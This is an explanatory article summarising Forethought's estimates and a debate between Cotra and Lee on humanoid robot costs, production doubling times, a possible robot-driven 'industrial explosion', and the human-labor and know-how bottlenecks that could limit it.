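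Prices should fall as production grows. Forethought put the cost of a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 in 2025, and used $100,000 for its calculations. In the hardware industries it looked at, costs halved with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production. If production doubled every year, the total number of humanoids ever made would grow about tenfold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029. That would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to between $10,000 and $40,000. This range is a rough guide, because Forethought found no trustworthy data on robots themselves.

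Cotra asked Lee whether people should extrapolate annual doublings once everyone agrees the bodies are good enough. He accepted that manufacturing costs become quite predictable at that point, but said repairs might not. If an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it isn't worth buying at any likely price. Short lifespans would also leave fewer robots in use. With annual doublings, manufacturers would make about 600,000 humanoids from 2026 to 2029, but if each lasted one year, only about 320,000 would still be working at the end of 2029.

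### Robots that build robots

So far people build most of each humanoid, so production grows only as fast as companies can hire workers and open factories. If robots could do all of that work, including mining the materials and building the factories, more robots would mean faster production of robots. If a group of robots and its machinery takes time T to produce an equal group, the number after time t is:

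N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Forethought calls the result an "industrial explosion" and estimates T in two ways. Both estimates assume today's machines and plentiful AI that can control them as well as people control their bodies.

The better estimate uses the value of factory output. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its own buildings and equipment each year, so reproducing them would take about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could make this two to four times faster, which gives a doubling time of a year or less.

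Forethought's other estimate is based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would repay its $100,000 cost in five months. But that price applies only if the factory already exists. Building new factories as well, and building them quickly, would lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, though cheap AI labour might then reduce it to about one year.

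Forethought acknowledges that these numbers are rough. Its note gives about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high, which makes either figure plausible.

Humanoid production is already doubling faster than this because the industry is tiny and can take workers, parts and factory space from much larger ones. An industrial explosion that began in 2028 would therefore barely change the number of humanoids in 2029. The explosion would matter later, when the humanoid industry had become too large to grow this way.

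Growth could then speed up, because more production makes robots cheaper to build. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings and the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. Even if this pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take no more than six years, so growth would have to hit a physical limit before then. Forethought puts that limit at a doubling every few days or weeks, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

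Before robots can do any of this, AI could provide a simpler boost by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces. Forethought multiplies gains from better workers (2 times), better-run firms (3 times) and office workers moving into manual jobs (2 times) to get roughly a tenfold increase in physical output. This estimate looks optimistic because it assumes that AI can make the average firm as productive as the best ones and that none of the gains overlap.

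### The last one percent

Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or fixing it when it breaks. The need for human labor would eventually limit an industrial explosion. If people still had to do 1% of the work and everyone moved into that 1%, output could grow up to a hundredfold before workers ran out, or up to twentyfold if people had to do 5%. If output doubled every year, even twentyfold growth would take more than four years.

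In practice, shortages would appear much sooner, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential metal and needs a person for one task, somebody has to be at that mine. Forethought similarly concedes that one type of factory, machine or infrastructure could hold back everything else if it is hard to expand and has no substitute.

Know-how is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Robots need chips, so robots that build robots would need this knowledge too.

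Cotra replies that companies have good reasons to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also rediscover much of it by trial and error. These arguments are reasonable for the 2030s but weaker for the next three years, because a failed experiment in a chip factory takes far more time and material than a failed attempt at a coding problem.

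Cotra and Lee are much further apart on when AI and robots could keep their own population growing without human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and has a median estimate of 50 years. Lee also expects that once a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person exists, it will take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more units.

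Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he is wrong. Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, but if most of those robots went to data factories, the rise mainly reflects what investors hope humanoids will be able to do.
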